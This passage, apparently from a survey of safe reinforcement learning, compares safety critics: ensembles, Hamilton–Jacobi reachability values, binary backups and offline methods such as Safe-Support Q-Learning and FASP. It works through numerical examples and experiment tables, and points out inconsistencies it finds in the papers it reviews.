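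The safety estimate in this test combined staying upright with forward speed. With only a yes-or-no signal for staying upright, COP-Q was no safer than separate networks, and its training was unstable for the hopper and the humanoid. The networks' safety estimates are nearly identical with such a signal, so small errors in the measured covariance have large effects. Most of the safety critics described so far learn from this kind of signal. COP-Q also doesn't distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of data.

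In navigation tasks with a cost budget, COP-Q kept costs near or under the limit and earned more reward than CAL, whose costs were almost zero.

### Warning a robot before it falls

Ju and colleagues train a safety critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright for a fixed number of steps. Because a single network can be overconfident in unfamiliar terrain, they train five and average the most pessimistic 40% of the predictions. If the five estimates of risk are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the plain average is 0.3, but the two highest average 0.5. The filter therefore intervenes at a lower average risk when the networks disagree.

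Disagreement also makes the filter's corrections weaker. The filter nudges the proposed action in the direction that improves predicted safety, and it multiplies the full correction by

g²/(g² + σ²/1000)

where g is the slope of predicted safety with respect to the action and σ is the standard deviation of the five predictions. With σ = 0.3 and a slope of 1, the factor is 0.9999, so the filter makes almost the full correction. With a slope of 0.01, the factor is about 0.5. A full correction in that case would be very large, because the action would have to change a lot to improve predicted safety at all. The factor therefore mostly prevents violent movements based on unreliable slopes. It is still the opposite of SEVI's rule, which intervenes whenever uncertainty is high.

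Ju and colleagues compared their critic with a fall predictor modelled on an earlier system, SafeFall. Both had to judge robots that were being pushed around more strongly than in training:

| | Ju and colleagues, flat ground | SafeFall, flat ground | Ju and colleagues, uneven ground | SafeFall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
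| Warning before a fall, in steps | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |

The new critic missed fewer falls and warned earlier, but it raised more false alarms. On flat ground, it warned about 0.6 seconds before the fall instead of 0.24. The error rates are hard to interpret, because the paper also reports accuracies of about 55% to 62%, which are inconsistent with the error rates as it defines them. With 8.0% missed dangers and 7.4% false alarms, for example, accuracy should be at least 92%.

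With the critic as part of a filter, the robot stayed upright more often than robots trained without a filter or with another learned filter, both when pushed and when its movements had random errors. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the filter became too cautious and the robot earned less reward. All of these tests were in simulation.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of the ensemble, because the two predictors in the table also differ in how they label states. In one example on uneven ground, a version of the critic that relied on a model of the robot's movement wrongly predicted a sharp drop in safety. The five networks' predictions differed widely at that moment, correctly indicating that the prediction was unreliable. The filter still corrected the action, even though the robot was in little danger.

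### Confident mistakes

All of these methods can fail when a critic is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. This happens easily with rare failures, because critics trained only on safe outcomes can all predict a risk near zero. Even 50 safe tries in a row are compatible with a risk of almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Training each critic on a different random sample of the records doesn't help, because no sample contains a failure. If one of the 50 tries had failed, about a third of the samples would miss it and the critics would disagree, so the ensemble would be more uncertain than if all 50 had been safe.

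Critics can also agree because of how they learn. In COX-Q, the critics all learn from the same pooled predictions, which can make them too similar on unfamiliar actions. Li and colleagues call this the method's main limitation. One remedy they suggest is adding a fixed random function to each network, so that the networks differ until training data makes them agree.

More varied networks won't help if the critic's input leaves out the danger. In the maze experiment described earlier, one filter's compressed camera image lost the position of a block. When this happens, safe and unsafe scenes give the critic similar inputs, even if it has plenty of data about both. If the critic models the mixed outcomes as chance, its epistemic uncertainty will be low.

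The agent's search for reward makes it more likely to act on the critic's confident mistakes. In the earlier example with ten unsafe but rewarding actions, the agent acted unsafely in 65% of such states. If an uncertainty check independently caught half of the critic's misses, the figure would fall to 40%. The critic would have rated the remaining unsafe actions as both safe and familiar, so neither check would stop them.

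False alarms from an uncertainty check can last, as can those from a risk check. SEVI's critic learns from failures and recoveries recorded before the task policy starts to practise. An action that is unfamiliar to the critic after this training stays unfamiliar, however safe it is, unless someone collects more data and retrains the critic.

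## Does another definition of the safety value make errors less harmful?

The corrections described so far are meant to bring a critic's estimates closer to the true risk value. But even a critic with no error can let an agent run into danger, because discounting gives distant failures very little weight. Several researchers have replaced the risk value with another quantity, such as the closest the agent will come to failure, or a yes-or-no answer to whether it is safe. These definitions can handle distant danger better, and they make many errors harmless. Errors at the boundary between safe and unsafe still matter, because the agent often goes there in search of reward.

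### An exact risk value can hide a certain failure

Suppose a car is ten steps from a wall and can stop in time only if it starts braking at least twelve steps away. A crash is now certain. At γ = 0.7, the exact risk value is 0.7^10, or about 0.028, so a filter with ε = 0.05 lets the car continue. The filter first blocks driving on at eight steps from the wall, four steps too late. At twelve steps, when braking would still have worked, the risk value of driving on was only about 0.014.

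A lower threshold doesn't solve this. At γ = 0.7, a certain failure in ten steps has the same risk value as a 4% chance of failure on the next step, so no threshold can separate the two.

Srinivasan and colleagues discount risk to limit how far back the signal from a failure propagates. A low γ also limits how far errors propagate. As an earlier section showed, bootstrapping can multiply the largest residual by up to 1/(1 − γ), and this factor is smaller when γ is lower.

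| γ | Exact risk value of a certain failure in ten steps | Certain failures that pass ε = 0.05 | Largest amplification of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 9 or more steps away | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 29 or more steps away | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 299 or more steps away | 100 |

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) shows that a discounted safety value is exactly the probability of staying safe until a random end time. At γ = 0.7, each step of the imagined episode has a 30% chance of being the last, so the episode lasts 3.3 steps on average. At γ = 0.99, it lasts 100 steps on average. This average length equals the amplification factor, so errors can grow a hundredfold in a critic of this kind with an average horizon of 100 steps.

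Discounting makes any distant event look less likely, so it makes the agent too bold if the critic predicts failure and too cautious if the critic predicts success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* found that discounted estimates of the chance of reaching a goal safely were too low, and used a compensation factor to raise them.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also discounts success over time. In principle, its safety value is above zero exactly when the agent has some chance of safely reaching a chosen set of states, however late. But with a discount factor of 0.7, guaranteed arrival in 30 steps has a value of about 0.00002, which a neural network could hardly distinguish from zero.

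### Safety as a distance

Control engineers often measure safety as a distance instead of a probability. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the designer supplies a safety margin, l(s), which is positive in permitted states and negative in failure states. A common choice is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin on the path ahead if the agent acts as safely as possible:

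V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of l)

Suppose a car is 20 metres from a line it must not cross. If it can stop within 15 metres, it can stay at least 5 metres from the line, so the safety value is 5. If it needs 25 metres to stop, it will end up 5 metres past the line, so the value is −5. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable, however many steps away it is. A higher safety value means less danger, the reverse of a risk value.

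The traditional way to compute V is to solve an equation on a grid that covers every possible state. With 100 points per variable, a system with five variables needs ten billion points, and each further variable multiplies this by 100. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five variables.

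A learner could try to avoid the grid by using a backup:

V(s) = min{l(s), max_a V(s')}

But this equation doesn't have a unique solution. If a robot stands still with a margin of 5, its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation becomes V = min{5, V}, and every number up to 5 satisfies it. A learner that starts with an estimate of −3 will stay at −3.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discounted safety backup:

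Q(s,a) = (1 − γ) · l(s) + γ · min{l(s), max_a' Q(s',a')}

We can think of the episode as ending now with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the present margin counts. With discounting, the only solution for the robot that stands still is 5. The backup is a contraction, so each full round of updates multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at most γ. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) explains, for a related method, that discounting removes the effect of a wrong starting point on the values over time.

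### What does an error near zero do?

If an action's true safety value is 5 metres, the filter allows it whether the estimate is 4.5 or 5.5. If the true value is −0.2, an overestimate of 0.5 gives 0.3, and the filter allows an action that makes failure unavoidable. A designer can require a value of at least 0.5 instead of 0, which protects against overestimates of up to 0.5 but blocks some actions that are safe by a narrow margin. Lowering ε for a risk value involves the same tradeoff, but here the designer can choose the buffer in metres.

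The backup also keeps overestimates of safety from building up beyond the present margin, l(s), because no training target can exceed it. Below that cap, choosing the action with the highest estimated value still introduces bias, and bootstrapping can spread it.

Discounting can also give the safety value the wrong sign. Suppose a drone is 10 metres from a boundary, drifts towards it at 1 metre per step and can't stop until it is 1 metre past it. The true safety value is −1. Fisac and colleagues' backup gives 7.7 at γ = 0.7, 3.8 at γ = 0.9 and −0.4 at γ = 0.99, so only a critic trained with γ = 0.99 would predict the violation. Hsu and colleagues note that their own discounted value, which also requires the agent to reach a target, is guaranteed to be cautious, but a safety-only value of this kind isn't. The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, but this weakens the contraction.

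Discounting doesn't have to change the sign of the safety value. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) gives a version that multiplies the margin k steps ahead by γ^k before taking the minimum. Because γ^k is positive, a negative margin stays negative. *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2025) proves that its discounted value is negative exactly in the unsafe states and that its backup is a contraction. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) gives a backup for reinforcement learning with the same two properties.

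For the drone, multiplying by γ^k at γ = 0.7 gives −0.7^11, or about −0.02. The sign is right, but an error of 0.03 is enough to reverse it. The new definition removes the distortion from an exact value, but at a low γ even a small error can give a learned value the wrong sign.

### Which rule finds the safe states?

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) reports an early comparison of the two kinds of critic on two small control tasks with known answers. In the first, the agent controlled a particle's acceleration and had to keep it on a short stretch of line. In the second, a simple car with constant speed had to steer to a circle. Each critic learned from data collected with random actions and had to estimate safety under the best possible controller.

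They compared Fisac and colleagues' backup with SQRL's ordinary risk backup and CSC's conservative one. They scored each critic by the probability that it ranks a random safe state as safer than a random unsafe one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Fisac and colleagues' backup scored close to 1 on both the particle and car tasks, with little variation over five runs. SQRL's did reasonably well on the particle task but not on the car task, and CSC's was consistently worse than SQRL's.

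SQRL's errors on the particle task must have come from learning, not from discounting. The task is deterministic, so an exact discounted risk would be zero in every safe state and above zero in every doomed one, and would rank them perfectly at any γ. One likely reason for the errors is that SQRL and CSC received only a failure signal, while the reachability critic received the distance to the boundary at every step. Chen, Francis and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but argue that cars can measure distances more easily than they can experience crashes.

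The comparison was also easier than normal training because the targets used the known best action, so training didn't require a search for it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the bias that the search creates.

### Looking more than one step ahead

Fisac and colleagues' backup missed about half of the dangers on a much harder problem. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict whether a simulated humanoid robot would break a safety rule under a fixed policy. The rule covered balance and, in one task, collisions with moving obstacles. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that one-step backups are the problem, because each update passes information about a fall back by only one step and every target depends on an estimate that may be wrong.

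Their method builds each target from a longer stretch of recorded experience:

1. It draws a random number of steps, n, which averages 1/(1 − λ).
2. It finds the smallest safety margin over those n steps.
3. With probability δ^n, it also looks up the critic's estimate at the end of the stretch, and uses that if it is smaller. Otherwise it ignores everything beyond the stretch.

With λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.99, the average stretch is 100 steps. The proof gives a contraction factor equal to the average of δ^n, which is about 0.5 here, so residuals can grow only about twofold rather than a hundredfold. The drawback is that ignoring the distant future can only make it look safer, and the appendix proves that the exact solution never overstates danger. This bias vanishes as λ approaches 1.

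The table shows how many of the states that led to a violation each critic rated as safe:

| Training target | Flat ground | Uneven ground | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, discounted | 49% | 60% | 60% |
| One step, almost no discounting (λ = 0) | 47% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 steps on average (λ = 0.5) | 32% | 45% | 48% |
| 100 steps on average (λ = 0.99) | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

Removing most of the discounting hardly helped, but learning from longer stretches of experience prevented most of the missed dangers. Slow learning therefore did more harm in this experiment than the definition of the safety value. Training lasted only 2,000 steps, so the one-step critics might have caught up with more time.

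When people pushed a real humanoid robot, the new critic missed 20% of unsafe states and the discounted one-step critic missed 45%. When they threw balls at it, the new critic missed 31% and the one-step critic missed 72%. In the pushing test, λ = 0.5 did slightly better than λ = 0.99. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that a critic trained on long stretches depends on predictable movements, which are rare when sensors are noisy.

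### A yes-or-no safety value

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, avoid discounting altogether. Their safety value, b(s,a), is 1 if failure is unavoidable after the action and 0 if the agent can still avoid failure forever. Their theory covers environments without randomness, where the backup is

b(s,a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min_a' b(s',a')

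and i(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. This resembles SQRL's backup with γ = 1, except that it assumes the safest next action. A crash in ten steps now has the same value as a crash on the next step.

A solution of this equation, also called a fixed point, is a set of labels that the backup leaves unchanged. The equation can have many solutions. Suppose a robot can stand on either of two platforms without falling, but can't move between them. The correct labels mark both platforms as safe. But if a critic marks the whole second platform as unsafe, the backup still leaves the labels unchanged, because every move from that platform either leads to a state marked unsafe or ends in a fall.

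Castellano and colleagues prove that nearly all such mistakes are false alarms. Every solution identifies a region where the agent can stay safe forever, except for one useless solution that labels everything unsafe. A solution cannot label a state as safe if failure from it is unavoidable, because the backup would carry that failure back to the state. If the robot can walk from one half of a platform to the other, a solution also cannot label only the second half as safe.

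Without contraction, wrong labels can last forever. If an undiscounted critic starts by labelling a safe platform 1, the next update computes 1 again from the neighbouring states, so the result depends on the initial labels. With γ = 0.9, the label would fall to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on towards 0.

The algorithm deals with this by including examples that the designer knows to be safe, such as states near a robot's balance point. It then repeats three steps:

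1. The agent acts at random among the actions labelled safe, and records what happens.
2. The backup computes new labels for the recorded actions, and the algorithm adds those with a label of at least 0.5 to its unsafe examples.
3. A neural network trains until it reproduces all the labels, and the algorithm recomputes them until they stop changing.

The cut-off at 0.5 changes how errors spread. If the network outputs 0.3 for a safe action, the label is still "safe" and the error disappears. If it outputs 0.6, the label becomes "unsafe" and the full error passes back to the earlier state. Small errors therefore don't add up over many steps, as they can with a risk value, but one error large enough to cross the cut-off can spread back through many steps.

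Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum that must not fall below the horizontal. The method led to fewer failures during training than Fisac and colleagues' backup with γ = 0.9999, and it was almost perfectly safe after training. The critic trained with that backup was perfectly safe only with a high threshold, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

The theorem requires the equation to hold in every state, but the algorithm can check only the transitions it has recorded. The paper's yes-or-no value also labels an action unsafe if failure is possible at all, so an action with a one-in-a-million risk of failure gets the same label as one that is certain to fail. If every action carries a small risk, the only correct labeling marks every action unsafe, which doesn't help the agent choose between them.

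### A penalty that grows with time

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, keep ordinary discounted Q-learning and change the reward. While the agent is outside the unsafe region, it receives a reward between 0 and 1 that increases with its distance from danger. If it enters the unsafe region at step t, it receives

−1/(γ^t · (1 − γ))

The factor γ^t in the denominator cancels the discounting, so the penalty discounted to the start of the episode is always −1/(1 − γ). This outweighs any reward the agent can collect before it fails. The exact value is therefore positive if the agent can stay safe and negative if it cannot avoid failure. The filter allows an action if its value is above 0 and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest value.

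At γ = 0.99, an agent that fails at step 10 has collected at most 9.6 in discounted reward. The penalty is worth −100, so the value is −90 or lower. If the agent fails at step 500, the reward can reach 99.3, and the value may be only −0.7. A fixed penalty of 100 at step 500 would by itself be worth only −0.7, and the doomed state could look almost perfectly safe.

The growing penalty creates a wide gap between safe states and those close to failure, so moderate errors there do no harm. The gap is narrow when failure is distant, and the critic also has to learn from very large penalties, about 15,000 at step 500 before discounting. The theory treats elapsed time as part of the state because the penalty depends on it. But the observations listed for the real-robot test contain only angles and their rates of change, so the critic lacked the information to predict the size of the penalty.

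In a simulated task, a car had to reach a goal on the far side of a forbidden circle. The table shows averages over ten runs:

| Method | Reward | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 46.4 | 2% |
| Risk Sensitive Policy Optimization | 13.4 | 86% |
| Large penalty for entering the circle | −2.1 | 100% |
| Adjustable weight on cost | 2.8 | 100% |
| Sue and colleagues' filter | 7.1 | 100% |

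The filter earned the most reward among the methods that were always safe, though results varied widely between runs. It used a threshold of 67.38 instead of the theoretical 0. Sue and colleagues chose this number by trying many settings, because their guarantee holds only when the safety value is exact.

They also used the filter to keep a soft robotic limb from bending more than 30 degrees. They trained the critic in a simulator whose predictions were typically off by about 15 degrees. The limb stayed within its limit only with a threshold of 90, which made the filter very conservative. A higher threshold can therefore make up for a poor critic but, as usual, it blocks more actions.

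### One value for reward and safety

A filter leaves the task policy free to keep proposing unsafe actions. In October 2026, Rao and Jayanth proposed a backup that builds safety into the value the agent maximises. Without the adversary they include to choose the worst disturbance, it is

Q(s,a) = (1 − γ) · min{r, l(s)} + γ · min{r + E[max_a' Q(s',a')], Q_safe(s,a)}

Here r is the reward, and Q_safe is the safety value of the agent's current policy, which the agent learns at the same time using Fisac and colleagues' backup. When γ is close to 1, the joint value is roughly the smaller of the future reward and the safety value. The safety value therefore caps the joint value, so no amount of reward can make an action attractive if its safety value is negative.

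The cap can also distort choices between safe actions. Suppose a shortcut has a future reward of 50 and a safety value of 2, and a detour has a reward of 40 and a safety value of 3. Both are safe, but their joint values are 2 and 3, so the agent takes the detour. To prevent this, the designer multiplies the safety margin by a constant, K. With K = 100, the caps are 200 and 300, both above the rewards, so the agent takes the shortcut.

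K also determines how much harm an error near zero can do. Suppose the shortcut's true safety value is −0.05, but the critic estimates 0.05. An ordinary filter with a threshold of 0 would allow the shortcut. With K = 100, the cap on the shortcut is 5, so the agent still prefers the detour. With K = 1,000, the cap is 50, and the agent takes the unsafe shortcut. A moderate K therefore makes small errors less harmful than a filter does, but a very large K removes this benefit.

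The theory needs a large K. Rao and Jayanth prove that in a finite problem with a table of values, learning converges to the highest reward that a safe policy can earn. The proof assumes that the agent updates Q_safe much faster than the joint value, and that the joint values get close enough to a set in which the best actions are all safe. K must also be at least

(2 − γ) · R/((1 − γ) · m)

where R is the largest reward per step and m is the smallest safety value that the safe policies have in any safe state. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and m = 0.1, this is 1,010. That is fine for exact values, but in the example above it would let the error through. In practice, they tune K by trial and set it as high as they can without making training unstable.

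They tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot. The table shows the average reward in four of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets. The last column gives whichever of three constrained methods earned the most reward.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | Constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,374 (0.00) |
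| Two-legged walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) |
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 941 (0.00) | 674 (0.05) | 1,252 (0.12) |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | 1,842 (0.01) | 547 (0.35) | 1,583 (1.56) |

JointSAC's average cost never exceeded 0.03 on any task. The safety filter was nearly as safe on most of them, but JointSAC earned more reward on 10 of the 11 tasks. This fits the argument that an agent does better when it learns to avoid danger than when a filter keeps overriding its actions.

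The costs were measured in tests after training, so they don't show how many accidents the agent had while it learned. Rao and Jayanth acknowledge that neural networks break the strict guarantee. Their method also needs a continuous safety margin and full knowledge of the state, which are often hard to provide outside a simulator.

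## What changes when the agent must learn without visiting unsafe states?

Most of the critics described so far learned about danger from failures, in simulation or under supervision. A surgical robot can't injure patients to learn which movements are harmful. Its critic has to estimate the risk of actions nobody has tried, and because the robot must not try them either, no outcome can correct a wrong estimate. Information about danger has to come from another source, such as a person who answers questions, a policy already known to be safe, or failures that someone else recorded.

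### Why trial and error isn't enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that can ask a mentor which action to take. They assumed that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Even so, they proved that in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although a perfectly safe policy exists.

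The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section gives no information about the others. With 1,000 sections and the standard settings, a wrong action has an average 0.025% chance of causing a catastrophe. But an agent that guesses is wrong half the time, so over 20,000 steps its chance of a catastrophe is 92%.

Real tasks usually have more structure. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for cases where the mentor follows a rule from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. An agent using it becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the rate at which it asks for help falls to zero. The agent asks when its situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim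 and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which some mistakes are permanent.

### Recorded data with and without failures

Without a mentor, the agent may have to learn from recorded data. If the data include failures, the critic can learn from them without the agent causing new ones. Data from safe trajectories alone don't show which untried actions are unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) calls for demonstrations that break the rules on purpose, so that the agent learns where the safe region ends.

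Expert demonstrations are a partial exception because experts avoid danger. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety function learned only from observations of experts. The function handled unsafe states that were missing from the data. However, an expert may also avoid a state because it is out of the way.

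Recorded failures don't solve the problem of unseen actions. *SMAC* (2026) lists three common remedies for reward critics. The designer can keep the policy close to the recorded actions, keep unseen actions out of the training targets, or lower their estimated values. For a safety critic, the last remedy means raising the estimated risk of unseen actions.

Keswani and colleagues use the second remedy. To approximate the lowest hazard among the recorded actions, they penalise a state's value more for being above an action's estimated hazard than for being below it. Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions with hazards of 0 and 1. If squared errors above count nine times as much as those below, the best fit is 0.1, close to the safer action's hazard, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. *V-OCBF* (2025) uses the same technique because fitting the average recorded behaviour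 makes the estimated safe region too small.

Penalising unfamiliar actions alone can leave an agent either too cautious to perform well or still unsafe. Keswani and colleagues tested CPQ, an older method that does this. In a task with a four-legged robot, CPQ had no violations but earned less reward than the worst recorded trajectory. In a task where a car presses buttons, it reached 40 times the safety limit. Their own method stayed within the limit on average in each of the 26 tasks.

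### How Safe-Support Q-Learning works

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) aim to keep the agent out of unsafe states throughout training. Their Q-function estimates reward and has no separate risk value. Safety comes from a behaviour policy, which they assume stays within a set of safe states. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to learn. A designer can write it by hand, train a network to imitate an existing controller, or fit it to recorded safe trajectories.

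If every path the behaviour policy could take is safe, any policy that uses only the same actions in the same states is also safe. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't respect this restriction, because its training target can rely on an untried action. Lim and colleagues replace that target with

r + γλ · log(Σ b(a'|s') · exp(Q(s',a')/λ))

where the sum covers all next actions a', and b is the behaviour policy's probability of each one. They smooth b slightly so that no probability is zero. The formula gives the best trade-off between estimated reward and staying close to b, and a larger λ keeps the target closer to the behaviour policy.

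Suppose the behaviour policy always takes one of two actions. The critic correctly values this action at 1 but wrongly values the untried one at 3. Smoothing gives the untried action a probability of 0.01. Ignoring the immediate reward and discounting, the targets are:

| Method | Target | Final policy's probability of the untried action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 3.00 | 100% |
| Safe-support, λ = 1 | 1.06 | 7% |
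| Safe-support, λ = 0.1 | 2.54 | almost 100% |

The formula reduces the influence of an overestimate by at most λ · log(1/b), which is 4.6λ here, so a large enough overestimate still affects the agent's choice.

The last column comes from the second stage, in which the method extracts a policy from the finished Q-function. This final policy takes each action with probability proportional to b(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/λ), and it can take actions that the behaviour policy never would. Lim and colleagues say that smoothing doesn't affect safety because the unsmoothed policy collects the data, but that is true only during training.

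For continuous actions, the method samples actions near those of the behaviour policy to estimate the target. It then trains a separate policy network to choose actions that have high Q-values and are likely under the behaviour policy. The states used to train this network come from a normal distribution instead of the data, so the policy may learn from Q-values in states the critic was not trained on.

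### Did it learn good and safe behaviour?

The first test was FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Ordinary Q-learning and the new method both learned from the same behaviour policy and outperformed it. The new method learned faster and varied less over five runs.

Ordinary Q-learning gave high, fairly uniform values to squares near the holes, while the new method's values rose smoothly along safe paths to the goal. Lim and colleagues interpret Q-learning's high values as overestimates, but those values might be partly correct. If every move goes where the agent intends, a square beside a hole is safe for an agent that never steps into the hole.

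In both methods, the Q-values of unsafe moves stayed at their starting value of zero because the agent never tried those moves. That did no harm in FrozenLake, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and no move can be worth less than zero. If each step had a reward of −1 instead, a starting value of zero would make the untried moves look best.

The second test was CartPole, with a pole angle above 9 degrees counted as unsafe. When the agent could only push left or right, the new method consistently reached the best possible return, while most of the alternatives failed or were unstable. With continuous forces, the new method also learned steadily when the behaviour policy was based on a controller. When the behaviour policy was fitted to recorded data instead, the method's value estimates were inaccurate and it was too cautious to perform well.

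At most levels of return, the new method's policies had fewer unsafe episodes than the alternatives, but they still had some. None of the alternatives had a safety critic or a cost limit, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the method is safer than an action filter.

### How FASP treats unsafe and unfamiliar actions

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, learn from recorded data that include violations. Their method, FASP, trains on extra examples that it generates itself:

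1. It scores each recorded action by the largest cost that follows within a fixed number of steps, multiplied by 0.95 for each step of delay. An action with a score above 0.5 counts as unsafe, so a cost of 1 marks up to 13 steps before it.
2. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses examples and reconstructs them, to generate new pairs of states and actions. A classifier learns to recognise the unsafe ones.
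3. It also asks the autoencoder for pairs with costs or scores outside the recorded range. If the autoencoder then reconstructs a pair badly, the pair counts as unfamiliar.
4. It trains the cost critic to keep its average estimate for unsafe and unfamiliar pairs above a chosen level, and the reward critic to keep its average below another.

The conservative loss described earlier raises the estimated risk of every action the policy proposes, whereas FASP raises it only for state-action pairs it identifies as unsafe or unfamiliar.

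FASP also lowers reward estimates because a high enough reward can outweigh a high cost. Suppose the agent maximises reward minus cost, and a safe action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 0. A dangerous action has an estimated reward of 20, and FASP has raised its estimated cost to 8. The agent still chooses the dangerous action, which scores 12 against 10 for the safe one. If FASP also lowers the dangerous action's estimated reward to 5, its score falls to −3 and the agent chooses the safe action. The reward loss as printed has the wrong sign, presumably a misprint, and would raise the reward estimates.

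### How large do the penalties have to be?

A proposition in Tao and colleagues' paper gives the weight needed to raise a cost estimate to the chosen level. If the critic is a table and no further steps follow, the result is

estimate = true cost + (weight/2) · (share of generated pairs / share of recorded data)

Suppose an action makes up 10% of the generated pairs and 1% of the recorded data. To raise its estimate from 0.02 to 0.5, the weight has to be at least 2 × 0.48 × 0.01/0.10, or about 0.1. The proof assumes that every action appears in the recorded data, so it doesn't cover the untried actions for which the penalty is most needed.

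Another proposition sets the penalty on reward. The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. The unsafe action earns the maximum reward, r_max, until it reaches an unsafe state within H steps, and then a penalty reward on every later step. The safe action earns the minimum, r_min, forever. It is still worth more if

penalty reward < r_max − (r_max − r_min)/γ^H

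With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty reward must be below −0.15 for H = 14 and below −1.73 for H = 100. The penalty must be larger when the danger is more distant because the agent collects more reward before reaching it.

However, the proof applies this number to each step, while the algorithm uses it as a limit on the whole Q-value. The difference matters when rewards are negative. If they lie between −1 and 0, the formula gives about −1.15 for H = 14, but a safe action can have a Q-value as low as −100. An unsafe action limited to −1.15 can then still have a higher Q-value than the safe one.

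### What did FASP achieve?

On nine simulated tasks, FASP's average cost was less than a tenth of the limit, and its cost stayed within the limit on every task. Its average reward was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is the reward of the best recorded trajectory. Only two methods had higher average rewards, and both had average costs above the limit. FISOR, the safest of the other methods on average, had an average reward of 0.48.

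Such comparisons depend heavily on settings. Tao and colleagues report that FISOR incurred 2.31 times the cost limit on a task where a four-legged robot had to run, while Keswani and colleagues measured 0.03 times the limit for the same method and task.

FASP also stayed within the limit when it trained on only a quarter of the data from three driving tasks, but a policy that imitated safe trajectories exceeded the limit. No experiment removed the reward penalty alone, so its contribution is unknown.

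The most informative experiment changed the score above which FASP treats an action as unsafe. The table shows reward, with cost as a multiple of the limit in brackets:

| Threshold | Car driving in a circle | Point robot reaching goals | Four-legged robot with a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03 (2.40) | 0.97 (4.50) | 1.21 (2.66) |
| 0.75 | 1.00 (0.89) | 0.83 (1.13) | 0.89 (1.22) |
| 0.50 | 0.67 (0.02) | 0.86 (0.46) | 0.83 (0.07) |
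| 0.30 | 0.62 (0.00) | 0.31 (0.13) | 0.41 (0.00) |
| 0.10 | 0.53 (0.00) | 0.29 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.00) |

At the strictest setting, the four-legged robot incurred no safety cost but received no reward. The best threshold differed between tasks, and a designer who has only recorded data can't run the agent to find it.

### Safe actions that are missing from the data

Suppose the lava bridge has railings, but the behaviour policy always takes the detour. Safe-Support Q-Learning gets no data about the bridge, and if λ is large, the final policy will almost never cross it. The method therefore depends on a behaviour policy that is safe and varied enough to include the good routes.

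Small risks in the behaviour policy can also grow when a reward-seeking policy takes the risky actions more often. Lim and colleagues allow a small chance of unsafe states in practice. If the behaviour policy takes an action with a 10% risk of failure on 1% of its steps, it fails on one step in a thousand. A reward-seeking policy that takes the same action on every step fails a hundred times as often.

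FASP relies on its labels and its test for unfamiliar actions, and both can be wrong. If a driver passes safely through a junction and then crashes through carelessness ten steps later, FASP labels the driving at the junction unsafe, even though a careful driver would have been fine. It may also classify the railed bridge as unfamiliar and raise its estimated cost. Since the agent only has recorded data, it can't cross the bridge and correct that estimate. A dangerous action can also escape the penalty if the autoencoder reconstructs it well.

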